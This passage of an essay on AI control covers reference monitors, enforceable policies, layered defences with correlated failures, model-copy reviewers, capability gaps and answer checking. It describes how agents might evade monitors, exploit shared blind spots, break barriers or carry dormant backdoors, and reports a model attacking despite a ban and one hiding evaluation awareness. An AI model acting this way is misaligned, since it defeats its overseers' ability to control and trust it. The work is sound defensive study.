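Anderson used a commercial operating system, GCOS III, as an example. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. The operating system was therefore part of the security mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to analyse. Penetration teams had broken its security several times. Anderson did not think such teams could certify a system, because a failed attack leaves the system's security unknown.

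#### Every relevant action reaches the monitor

For an AI agent, a monitor usually sits between the agent and its tools. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual cycle. The monitor suspends each tool request and works out what state the system would be in if the tool ran. It then either blocks the request and sends the agent an explanation, or lets the tool run and records the new state.

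Monitoring protects only against actions that go through the monitor. *Kairos* notes that a monitor placed where the agent calls its tools observes only the actions the agent declares, so *Kairos* puts its monitor at the boundary of the whole system, where all input and output must pass. Complete coverage is hard to achieve even when it is the goal. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system that checks agents' tool use, claimed coverage of all 123 paths from the agent to the system. Its author later withdrew the claim after a new count found 59 paths, of which the system checked 43. The system covered all the agent's tools but left some lower-level paths unchecked. Other builders should probably recount their own paths too.

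#### The agent cannot alter the monitor

Schneider requires that the program be unable to change the monitor's rules or its record of the current state. Companies often write rules for an AI agent into its instructions, but *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains why such rules are not a reference monitor. The model reads them in the same stream of text as the untrusted material they are supposed to govern, and that material can override them, however carefully they are worded. Järviniemi and colleagues' experiments fit this account, since Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an explicit ban. A monitor outside the model would not have relied on the model to follow the ban.

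Using a second AI model as the monitor puts the check outside the agent, but the second model still has to read text that the agent controls. Such a monitor may be very useful, but it is not a reference monitor in Anderson's sense because it falls far short of his third requirement, that the monitor be small enough to analyse completely. Engineers could verify a kernel as small as seL4, but nobody can completely analyse billions of trained weights.

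#### The monitor can prevent the violation

Schneider noticed that some safety properties are impossible to enforce because time keeps passing after a program is terminated. For example, "No user waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, since a violation shows up as soon as the ten seconds have passed, but terminating the program does not prevent the violation. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by ending the program.

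*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) made this precise by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. It compares two rules. The first forbids logging in until more than three time units have passed since a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or the passage of time, but it can enforce the rule by blocking the login. The second requires a delivery within three time units of each request. If no delivery comes, a tick of the clock breaks the rule, and the monitor can only record the violation.

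They proved that a monitor can enforce a policy exactly when three conditions hold. The system must comply at the start. An algorithm must be able to decide, for any finite history, whether the run can still turn out to be acceptable. And whenever a violation becomes unavoidable, the cause must be an action the monitor could have prevented. A company can therefore use a monitor to enforce a rule that no change goes live within an hour of a failed test, but not to guarantee that the agent will repair every security flaw within a day.

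Physical systems often break the last condition, because once a car is about to crash, blocking its next action may not prevent the crash. *ProbGuard* (Wang et al., 2025) describes a monitor for self-driving vehicles and household robots that intervenes earlier, when the estimated probability that the system will stay safe from its current state falls below a threshold chosen by the user. This requires the prediction that ordinary monitors avoid, so the monitor can offer only probabilities. Where possible, a simpler solution is to forbid an earlier step that the monitor can prevent, such as driving too close to the car in front, and accept that the restriction will sometimes be unnecessary.

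### Whether the rule captures the worry

Even a perfect monitor enforces only the rule that somebody wrote. Schneider's automaton prevents messages from being sent after a file has been read only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending one. The people who write the rule have to find all of these ways, including any that are not obvious. This is the definability problem, and computability theory does not help solve it.

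*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests rules written in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing. These rules can cover several steps and the data that passes between them, so a company can distinguish harmful sequences from harmless ones more finely than Schneider's two states allow. But the finer rules depend more on what the record of the agent's actions contains, and an attacker may be able to write into that record.

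If a rule language is too expressive, questions about the rules themselves can become undecidable. Ray (2026) proved in *What Can Be Enforced?* that if the rules can use two counters that go both up and down, no algorithm can decide in general whether a given set of rules would ever block anything. The monitor can still apply such rules one step at a time. Ray also describes a more limited language that avoids the problem and can still express spending caps and a ban on sending anything after a user withdraws permission.

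#### "No release without approval"

The most important rule for the software agent fits the theory well. Let c be the exact text of a change. The rule is:

For every release(c), there is an earlier approve(c) by an authorised person.

The monitor keeps a list of approved changes and releases only those. If the agent alters a change after approval, even by one character, the result is a different c and needs a new approval. A violation happens at a definite moment, when an unapproved change goes live, and the release system can prevent it. The rule holds for every strategy the agent might try, as long as the company ensures that there is no other route to the live systems and that the agent cannot edit the list or forge an approval. In terms of the control claim, the set Π of strategies can grow without weakening this part of the defence, unless the agent becomes able to break one of these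 conditions.

But the company's real worry is that the agent will destroy or leak customers' records, and an approved change can do that too. The monitor guarantees that somebody approved the change, but not that they understood it.

#### "No subtly harmful design"

Suppose the company adds a rule against changes with a subtly harmful design. The release system records who submitted a change, which files it affects and whether the tests passed, but a harmful design is not an event it can record. To define a harmful design, the company would have to describe what the changed software might do in every situation and which of those results count as harm. Even then, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm could apply such a definition correctly to every possible change.

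The company can sometimes catch the harm later. If a bad change makes the live system try to send customers' records to an unknown address, a monitor on outgoing traffic can block the transfer even if no one has noticed the flaw in the design. Monitors make sense wherever harm would take a recognisable form, but they work only for harms that someone has thought to define. If the flaw lets an outsider pass as a legitimate customer, the resulting requests may look normal.

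Otherwise, a person or an AI model has to read the change and judge what it means. Schneider's theorem does not cover that judgement, because it assumes the monitor can reliably tell whether a step is forbidden. Ray's version of the result for AI agents makes this assumption explicit. It covers a cap on daily payments, because a program can add up the payments, but it does not by itself cover a ban on emailing personal information to strangers, because only a fallible judge can determine what counts as personal information.

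A fallible judge has to trade missed violations against false alarms. Ray gave 23 AI judges the same 132 short instructions, 35 of them harmful, and measured how often each judge rated a harmful instruction as more suspicious than a harmless one. Guessing would give 50%, and the judges scored between 66% and 86%. Ray then set the threshold for one small model, Gemma-2-9B, to keep missed violations below 10%. The model missed about 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones. With a target of 5%, every judge had to block everything.

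These figures probably make AI judges look worse than they are. The instructions came without the context that a real monitor would have, and stronger models should do better. With so few harmful examples, Ray also had to choose very cautious thresholds to be confident of a low miss rate. But better judges would still face the trade-off unless they made no mistakes. *Kairos* reaches a similar conclusion about intent, which nobody can fully specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or refuse will either refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

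Errors also change what happens when an agent keeps trying. An agent that submits an unapproved change a hundred times fails a hundred times. But suppose that a judge misses a proportion β of harmful proposals, independently each time. The chance that at least one of H harmful proposals gets through is:

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ

With a miss rate of 1% and a hundred independent attempts, the chance that the judge misses at least one is about 63%. The company can avoid most of that risk by ending the run at the first refusal, as Schneider's monitors do, but this will also end many honest runs if the judge often raises false alarms.

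If the agent continues after a refusal, the refusal can also affect what it does next. Ray ran an agent on 389 tasks with and without a judge. In 34 of them an attack succeeded only without the judge, but in 5 an attack succeeded only with it. A company therefore cannot predict a judge's performance just by scoring it on records of an agent that ran unblocked.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing safe behaviour, found that monitors offer the best combination of practicality and demonstrated benefit, but that their guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead. It also found that verification with the help of language models lacks formal soundness. A company can reasonably use both methods, but it should keep track of which rules a simple program can check and which require judgement. It can ignore how clever the agent is only for the rules a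 program can check, and only if the agent cannot get around the monitor or tamper with it.

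## Layered defences and the independence they need

Security engineers usually respond to fallible checks with defence in depth, which means placing several safeguards between an opponent and the harm so that the failure of one is not enough to cause it. Extra safeguards help a great deal if they fail on different occasions, but very little if they all fail together.

### Principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that nobody had a complete method for building a large system without security flaws. They instead offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. One of these, that the system must check every access, is also a condition on Anderson's reference monitor. Much of AI control in practice applies three others: least privilege, fail-safe defaults and separation of privilege. These three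 differ in how much they depend on recognising an opponent.

Least privilege does not depend on detecting bad intent. A software agent given only invented customer records cannot leak real ones, whatever its aims. Saltzer and Schroeder add that if somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. The difficulty is deciding how much access a task needs. People tend to grant too much for open-ended tasks, and if the agent can request more access while it works, someone has to judge whether each request is honest.

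Fail-safe defaults mean that the system forbids everything its designers have not explicitly permitted. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which never lets outsiders in and lets insiders out only in an emergency. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this principle makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer forgets to permit something legitimate, work stops and somebody soon complains, whereas nobody may notice a missing prohibition until an attacker exploits it.

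For the software agent, the rule against release without approval is a safe default if it still holds when the monitor has crashed or the reviewer is on holiday. The rule doesn't depend on any assumption about the agent's aims. Its drawback is that urgent repairs have to wait until a broken monitor is fixed, which tempts staff to build a way around the rule.

Separation of privilege requires two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection. Saltzer and Schroeder give bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons as examples. In the software company, the agent can write a change but only an engineer can approve it. The lock only checks that both keys are present, so it protects the company only if the engineer would refuse a harmful change. The engineer can do that only after noticing something wrong, which means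 the principle depends partly on detection. The two keyholders must also be separate in practice, because the agent comes close to holding both keys if the engineer relies on its summaries to approve changes.

Another of the eight principles, least common mechanism, is to minimise whatever all users share and depend on. Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking of shared programs on the large computers of the time, but it suits safeguards just as well.

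### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that three checks examine every change and that each misses 10% of harmful ones. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same harmful change is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now add a common-cause failure, a single cause that makes several supposedly separate defences fail together. It might be a misleading document that all three checks rely on. If it defeats all three 2% of the time, and they fail independently otherwise, the total becomes:

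0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021, or 2.1%

That is about twenty times worse, and further checks of the same sort hardly help:

| Number of checks | Missed if failures are independent | Missed with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.01% |

No number of checks can bring the last column below 2%. Halving the common cause to 1% would cut the total for three checks to about 1.1%, a much larger reduction than a fourth check would give. But the common cause is easy to overlook, because a company that tested each check separately would find a miss rate of 11.8%, not much above the 10% it expected.

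Strictly speaking, layers do not have to be independent. The exact formula for three checks A, B and C is:

Pr(all miss) = Pr(A misses) × Pr(B misses, given that A missed) × Pr(C misses, given that A and B missed)

So each layer has to catch a good share of whatever the earlier layers missed. In the example with the common cause, the third check misses only 11.8% of all harmful changes but about 70% of those that the first two missed.

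A company can measure the joint miss rate directly by having its red team attack all the layers at once. With 300 attempts, a joint miss rate of 2.1% would produce about six successful attacks, while a rate of 0.1% would most likely produce none. This testing becomes impractical when the claimed rate is extremely low. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at such levels, no experiment can justify the assumption that separate programs fail independently, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

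The 2% figure also depends on the common cause occurring by chance. A hostile agent that can tell when the common cause is present may act only then, just as it might exploit a known gap in a single check.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers had already built systems on the hope that teams working separately would make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. A simpler form runs two versions and reacts when they disagree. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two versions of a program to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used two to control signals.

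Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

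Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests. Knight and Leveson's statistical model implies that if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on 936, including all 323. If those two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

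Earlier users had already debugged the specification, so the students' mistakes were not just misreadings of an unclear one. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. With perfect precision this makes no difference, but computers round numbers, and in borderline cases the rounding changed the answer. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so people with different training go wrong in the same places. They also suggest that compilers and tests may remove individual slips but leave shared misunderstandings.

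The experiment covered only one problem, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Redundancy can still help despite the result. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed on the same test, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right on all million tests. But it is a mistake to calculate a system's reliability by multiplying failure rates, because that assumes the failures are independent.

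Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with multiple versions of the same program, now that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Cost used to be the main objection. But versions written by one model may well have more in common than those written by 27 students did.

Nancy Leveson later extended the criticism to layered defences in general. Safety specialists often picture defences as slices of Swiss cheese, an image from the psychologist James Reason, in which an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson objected to models that treat these holes as independent events that coincide. When a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, several safety systems were out of action or inadequate on the same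 night. Cost-cutting had weakened one system after another. Multiplying their failure rates, as if the failures were independent, would have made their simultaneous failure look almost impossible.

A software company could do something similar on a smaller scale. Facing a deadline, it might widen the agent's access, hurry its reviewers and make its monitor less sensitive, all in the same week. Layers can also weaken each other, since an engineer may read a change less carefully if they know an AI monitor has already passed it. Leveson prefers to look at what keeps the safeguards working over time, including the managers who pay for them.

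### Traitors and copies

N-version programming deals with accidental errors. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) considers components that may send false or conflicting information. In its example, generals camped around a city can communicate only by messenger, and a commander sends the others an order to attack or retreat. All the loyal generals must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order. A traitor can send any message, including different messages to different generals.

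Three generals cannot solve this problem if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose lieutenant A receives an order to attack, but lieutenant B claims to have received an order to retreat. Either B is lying or the commander sent conflicting orders, and A cannot tell which. The commander may be loyal, so A has to attack. By the same reasoning, if B did receive an order to retreat, B has to retreat. A disloyal commander can therefore split two loyal lieutenants by sending them different orders.

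In general, n parties can reach agreement despite up to f traitors only if:

n ≥ 3f + 1

Ten parties can cope with three traitors, and a hundred can cope with 33. Unforgeable signatures remove this limit, because a lieutenant can then prove what the commander ordered. A company with a trusted program to count its reviewers' votes needs only an honest majority, or n ≥ 2f + 1.

The theory partly suits AI control, because it allows faulty parties to coordinate and deceive as cleverly as they like. But it assumes a limit on how many there are, and copies of one model can break that limit all at once. Suppose a company has ten copies of a model review each change. Allowing for three faulty reviewers may be ample if copies only occasionally go wrong by chance, but a fault in the model's weights will be in all ten. The copies can also behave perfectly until they all go wrong together. Banerjee and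 Aarne describe backdoors that stay dormant until a particular trigger appears, and ten copies reading the same change will all see the same trigger.

It is safer to count models than copies. A group of 40 reviewers can tolerate 13 faulty ones. If the group consists of ten copies each of four different models, one bad model makes ten reviewers faulty, which is within the limit. If a single model supplies 20 of the 40, its failure alone exceeds the limit.

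A company could also let any reviewer veto a change. One honest reviewer would then be enough to stop a harmful change, but a faulty one could block all work. Giving each copy of a model a veto helps against chance errors, but adds little if every copy has the same aims as the agent that wrote the change.

This is close to current practice. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that AI monitors are now the main way developers oversee the agents they use internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own models. The paper calls for outside evaluators to test, among other things, the developers' claim that the monitors are trusted.

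### How often different models make the same mistake

A company can choose a monitor from a different developer, and this seems likely to make shared faults rarer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how different such models really are. They took the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. If the models had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed only as often as chance allows. They agreed much more:

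| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

We should expect models to share some wrong answers, because some are more tempting than others. But two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

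Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for shared developers and other known similarities. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5.5 percentage points more often, while coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On HuggingFace, a shared company or a shared architecture mattered more than accuracy. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the models' confidence. Buying a monitor from another company therefore probably helps, but the buyer cannot assume that the monitor's mistakes will be independent of those of the model it checks.

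Shared mistakes also distort how models judge each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, less accurate models scored too high because the mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. More accurate models scored too low because they were marked down wherever its own answer was wrong. Control often uses a weaker trusted model to monitor a stronger agent. If this pattern carries over, the monitor will raise false alarms about good work beyond its ability and miss the errors it shares with the agent.

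More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models may have lowered the vote's accuracy, but if the models' mistakes had been independent, voting should have more than made up for that.

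A company needs to know how often its checks on code changes are wrong about the same change. How often they agree when both are wrong doesn't measure this, because each check gives one of two verdicts, so two wrong checks always agree. The Colombian benchmark gives some indication. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all of them failed together on 1.6%. Fifteen independent models would all fail on only 0.003% of questions, even if each got half of them wrong.

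The 98.4% is less encouraging than it might look for a company that lets any of its monitors raise an alarm. On a multiple-choice test, some model will often be right by luck, and the benchmark paper found no way to recover the right answer from the models' responses alone. A company that investigated every alarm from 15 monitors would also have to deal with all of their false alarms.

Some of the agreement between models comes from flawed test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them should have chosen the most popular wrong answer to each question. On one question all 37 gave the same answer, and on six others 36 did. In cases like these, the models agreed because the question was flawed. Reports of correlated errors therefore probably exaggerate the correlation somewhat,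 although flawed questions could hardly explain all of it.

All of these figures measure honest mistakes on exam-style questions, so they are not estimates of how often two monitors would miss the same sabotage. That rate could be lower, because reviewing code gives a monitor more evidence than a multiple-choice question does. It could also be much higher, because a hostile agent picks its actions with the monitors in mind, and an agent that makes the same mistakes as its monitor may more easily guess what the monitor will miss.

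### Layers of different kinds

The natural reply is to combine layers that work in different ways. An access limit fails if someone misconfigures it or the software enforcing it has a flaw. A human reviewer can fail when tired, rushed or deceived. A tool that measures the model's internal activity fails if it misreads that activity. These causes are largely unrelated. An explanation might persuade both a human reviewer and an AI monitor, for example, but it cannot change a file's permissions.

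*The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (Mickens, 2026) makes a stronger version of this argument. A language model calculates with numbers, and what it writes may not represent how it reached its answer. Any safeguard that relies on the model's language can therefore fail for the same reason. Mickens includes monitors that read a model's written reasoning, models that criticise their own answers, and probes that search internal activity for features defined in words. Mickens argues that all of these need a layer of isolation beneath them that works without reading the model's language.

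One of Mickens's proposals is taint tracking, in which the system labels all data that the model produces and anything computed from it. The company lists in advance the parts of the system that labelled data must never influence. For the software agent, these might include the list of approvals and the monitor's settings. The system can enforce these restrictions without knowing the agent's reasons, but someone still has to identify every part that needs protection.

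Banerjee and Aarne similarly combine four kinds of protection against tampering with a model: securing developers' computers, auditing the training data, auditing the finished model, and AI control. These act at different stages, so a poisoned document that gets past the data audit may still show up when auditors test the model. But in the fictional attack they describe, a single theft defeats both the secure computers and the data audit. Foreign agents steal engineers' login details, use their access to learn how the company filters its training data, and then plant data that will pass the filter. Layers run by one company also share its managers, budget and administrators, which was Leveson's point.

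Measurements of internal activity are the newest of these layers, and they are becoming more urgent. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that the company's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, had moved much of its effort to safety work likely to be useful within about 18 months. One reason was a concern that monitors which read a model's outputs and written reasoning will become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that inspects internal activity could still find useful evidence when the written reasoning reveals little, so the two layers have different weaknesses.

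They may share some weaknesses too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. One part writes a description of the activity, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this.

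However, both parts of the tool start out as copies of the model they examine, so they might inherit any blind spot or hidden aim it has. The training also does not directly reward faithful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sensibly checked their audit findings by independent methods.

Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also notes that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. Such a monitor can still help a company a lot if it catches some of what the other layers miss, but the company would be unwise to give the software agent wider access because the monitor had found nothing.

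## The capability gaps that control depends on

Layers of imperfect safeguards protect a company only while the model can't get through all of them, which depends on how capable the model is compared with its safeguards. This comparison involves several gaps, though people often discuss it as a single gap between the model and everyone in charge of it. The model faces people who judge its actions, people who test the safeguards by playing the attacker, and technical barriers that limit what it can reach. It may be far from able to break the barriers but much more capable than the judges, or the reverse.

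### Judges, testers and barriers

In the software company, an engineer and a trusted model read each change the agent proposes and decide whether it would do harm. If the agent understands the software much better than they do, it can write a harmful change that looks sound to both of them, and they will approve it. The rule against releasing changes without approval is still followed, but it no longer prevents the harm. The company also gets no warning, because the review appears normal.

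If the red team is less able than the model, the safeguards are no weaker, but the company underestimates the risk and may give the agent wider access or employ fewer reviewers. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, reported on a British study in which weaker attacks understated one retired monitor's miss rate. The measured rate rose from under 1% to as much as 23% when the researchers prepared the attacks better.

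Red teams have some advantages that help offset a model's ability. They can know exactly how the safeguards work, try again after each failure and take months over it. But they may lose the advantage of time. If a company changes its tools and procedures every few weeks, and a model can do the equivalent of three months' thinking in a few days, the model may have thought about the current arrangement for longer than any human has, since the arrangement is only a few weeks old. The company can't test arrangements that don't exist yet, but it can test under deliberately pessimistic assumptions and hope that the result carries over to later arrangements.

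The barriers, which include access limits, isolated test machines and the system that releases approved changes, have to withstand the model's skill at finding software flaws. If the model can break through them, it can make changes without review, so the quality of the reviewers no longer matters. A single break-in could also give it access to the list of approvals and the monitor's settings, which would defeat several layers at once.

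Each of these comparisons depends on time, tools and information as well as intelligence. An engineer with a week, a test machine and a full record of how the agent arrived at a change can judge code she could not have written herself, but she probably can't if she has thirty seconds per change. A company can therefore narrow the gap between the agent and its reviewers by paying for more of the reviewers' time, as well as by finding better reviewers.

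### The usable range

A model has to be capable enough to be worth deploying but not capable enough to defeat the safeguards. If we treat capability as a single number, this gives a usable range:

u ≤ c < d

Here c is the model's capability, u is the level at which it becomes worth using, and d is the level at which it could defeat the safeguards. The model can defeat them either by deceiving the people and software that judge its actions or by breaking the barriers, so d is whichever of these levels is lower:

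d = min(d_judges, d_barriers)

The red team doesn't appear in this formula because its ability changes only what the company believes about d. If the red team is weak, the company may deploy a model that is above d while believing it is well below.

The range of capability in which an agent is useful but unable to escape can be empty. If a company wants an agent to find flaws in operating systems, and an operating system of the same kind contains the agent, then the agent would need the same skill to escape as it needs to do its job. The range is much wider for an agent that translates letters to customers, because a good translator doesn't need to know anything about breaking into computers. An agent that writes software is somewhere in between, because writing good code and finding flaws in code draw on much of the same knowledge.

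Stricter safeguards raise d, but they often raise u as well. An agent that waits two days for each approval has to be better at its job to be worth using, and an agent with no access to anything is safe but useless. A company gets more from safeguards that barely hinder the agent's work, such as giving it invented customer records that serve just as well for testing.

Redwood Research holds that companies can meet its standard for "early transformatively useful AIs" without fundamental research breakthroughs. That would mean the range is not empty when AI first becomes transformatively useful. The word "early" matters because the best models keep improving, while d stays fixed unless somebody improves the safeguards. Slower capability growth would delay the point at which models reach d.

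A single number describes these capability gaps only crudely, and d varies a great deal from task to task. For some tasks, a weak judge can catch any wrong answer, however capable the model that produced it.

### Checking an answer without being able to produce it

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A sudoku that takes an hour to solve may take only a minute to check. Randomness can make checking easier still, as in Freivalds' algorithm for verifying matrix products.

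The task is to multiply two matrices, which are square tables of numbers. For tables with n rows and n columns, the method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications. Suppose that a company gives matrices A and B to a powerful machine it doesn't trust, and the machine returns a matrix C that is supposed to be their product. The company can check C as follows:

1. Choose a column r of n random entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
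2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and reject C if this differs from the result of step 2.

Each of these multiplies a table by a single column, which takes about n² steps, so the checker never has to multiply two tables. A correct C always passes, and a C with any error passes with probability at most one half.

To see why, let D = AB − C be the table of errors. A wrong C leaves at least one entry of D that isn't zero, say the one in row i and column j. C passes only if multiplying D by r gives zero in every row, so for row i we need:

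s + Dᵢⱼrⱼ = 0

where s is the contribution from the rest of the row. Suppose the checker has already chosen every entry of r except rⱼ, so that s has a definite value. If rⱼ is 0, the left-hand side is s. If rⱼ is 1, it is s + Dᵢⱼ, which is a different number because Dᵢⱼ isn't zero. At most one of the two can equal zero, so the random choice of rⱼ exposes the error at least half the time.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose that the machine returns 51 in place of the 50. The four possible choices of r give:

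| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

One check misses this error half the time, so 20 checks, each with a fresh r, all miss it with probability (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the school method takes about 10¹² multiplications, while 20 checks take about 6 × 10⁹ steps, more than 160 times fewer.

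The bound holds for every wrong C, however capable the opponent who chose it, which is a worst-case guarantee that most cryptography can't offer. However, the company has to choose r after it receives C. In the example, a machine that knew r would be (1, 0) could have put anything in the second column. The arithmetic also has to be exact, because a checker that tolerates small rounding errors can miss small deliberate ones.

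Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalized this idea in 1989 as program checking. Their checker takes a program, an input and the program's answer, and may run the program on other inputs. If the program is right on every input, the checker accepts the answer. If the answer is wrong, the checker must reject it with a probability as close to 1 as the user chooses. The checker tests one answer at a time, which is usually all the user needs. It doesn't establish that the program is correct on every input, which Rice's theorem shows no algorithm can decide for arbitrary programs.

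One of their examples concerns networks of dots joined by lines. The problem is to decide whether two networks are the same except for the labels on their dots, and no known method is fast in every case. Suppose an untrusted program outputs that they are different. The checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels, and queries the program on whether the shuffled network is the same as the first of the original two. If the networks are different, a correct program's answer always matches the checker's choice. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no information about which one the checker picked, so each round exposes the false output with probability one half. If the program instead outputs that the networks are the same, the checker uses further queries to find which dot corresponds to which, then compares the lines itself.

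Blum and Kannan had ordinary programs in mind, which answer a question the same way regardless of earlier questions. A model can remember earlier questions and adapt its answers to them. The check on networks still works, because memory doesn't reveal the coin toss, but some other checks require the program to answer consistently. Researchers have since developed ways for a weak device to hand a long computation to a powerful machine and get back the result with a proof that the device can check quickly.

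### Proofs that no one has to understand

Mathematics now provides a striking case of weak checkers overseeing strong solvers. In the proof language Lean, every step of an argument has to follow from explicit rules, and a fairly small program called the kernel can check each step without any mathematical insight. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that in November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions that Lean can check.

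A reader can check whether such a theorem is true by reading only its statement and the definitions it uses, and can skip the proof. Someone has to read these carefully, because a subtle mistake in a definition can turn a famous conjecture into a different and much easier statement. The AI agent that swapped two fields in an encryption key, described earlier, had a valid proof of a specification that did not rule out the mistake.

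The kernel could also contain a bug that lets a false proof through, and a capable opponent might look for one. This moves the problem from the judges to the barriers, where it is much easier to manage because experts can examine a small kernel and a company can run the same proof through a second checker written by other people.

A company could check only some of the software agent's work this way. If the agent writes a faster sorting routine, a simple program can confirm that each output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If it moves customers' records to a new database, the company can compare the old records with the new ones. But there is no such test for a task like "make the payments page less confusing." Even for the sorting routine, the company would have to run the code where it can't affect anything else, because code that produces a correct output may still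 do something harmful along the way.

### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers sometimes cannot say in advance what the right action is, but can say which states are safe and how to get back to one. The computer scientist Lui Sha built the Simplex architecture on this idea. A complex, high-performance controller runs the system most of the time, while a simple controller that engineers understand thoroughly stands by. A decision unit monitors the system and switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, which had a new, sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary controller based on the older control laws of the Boeing 747.

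Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can still bring the system to safety, and x the present state. The decision unit lets the complex controller continue only if:

next(x, a) ∈ R, for every action a that it could take before the next check

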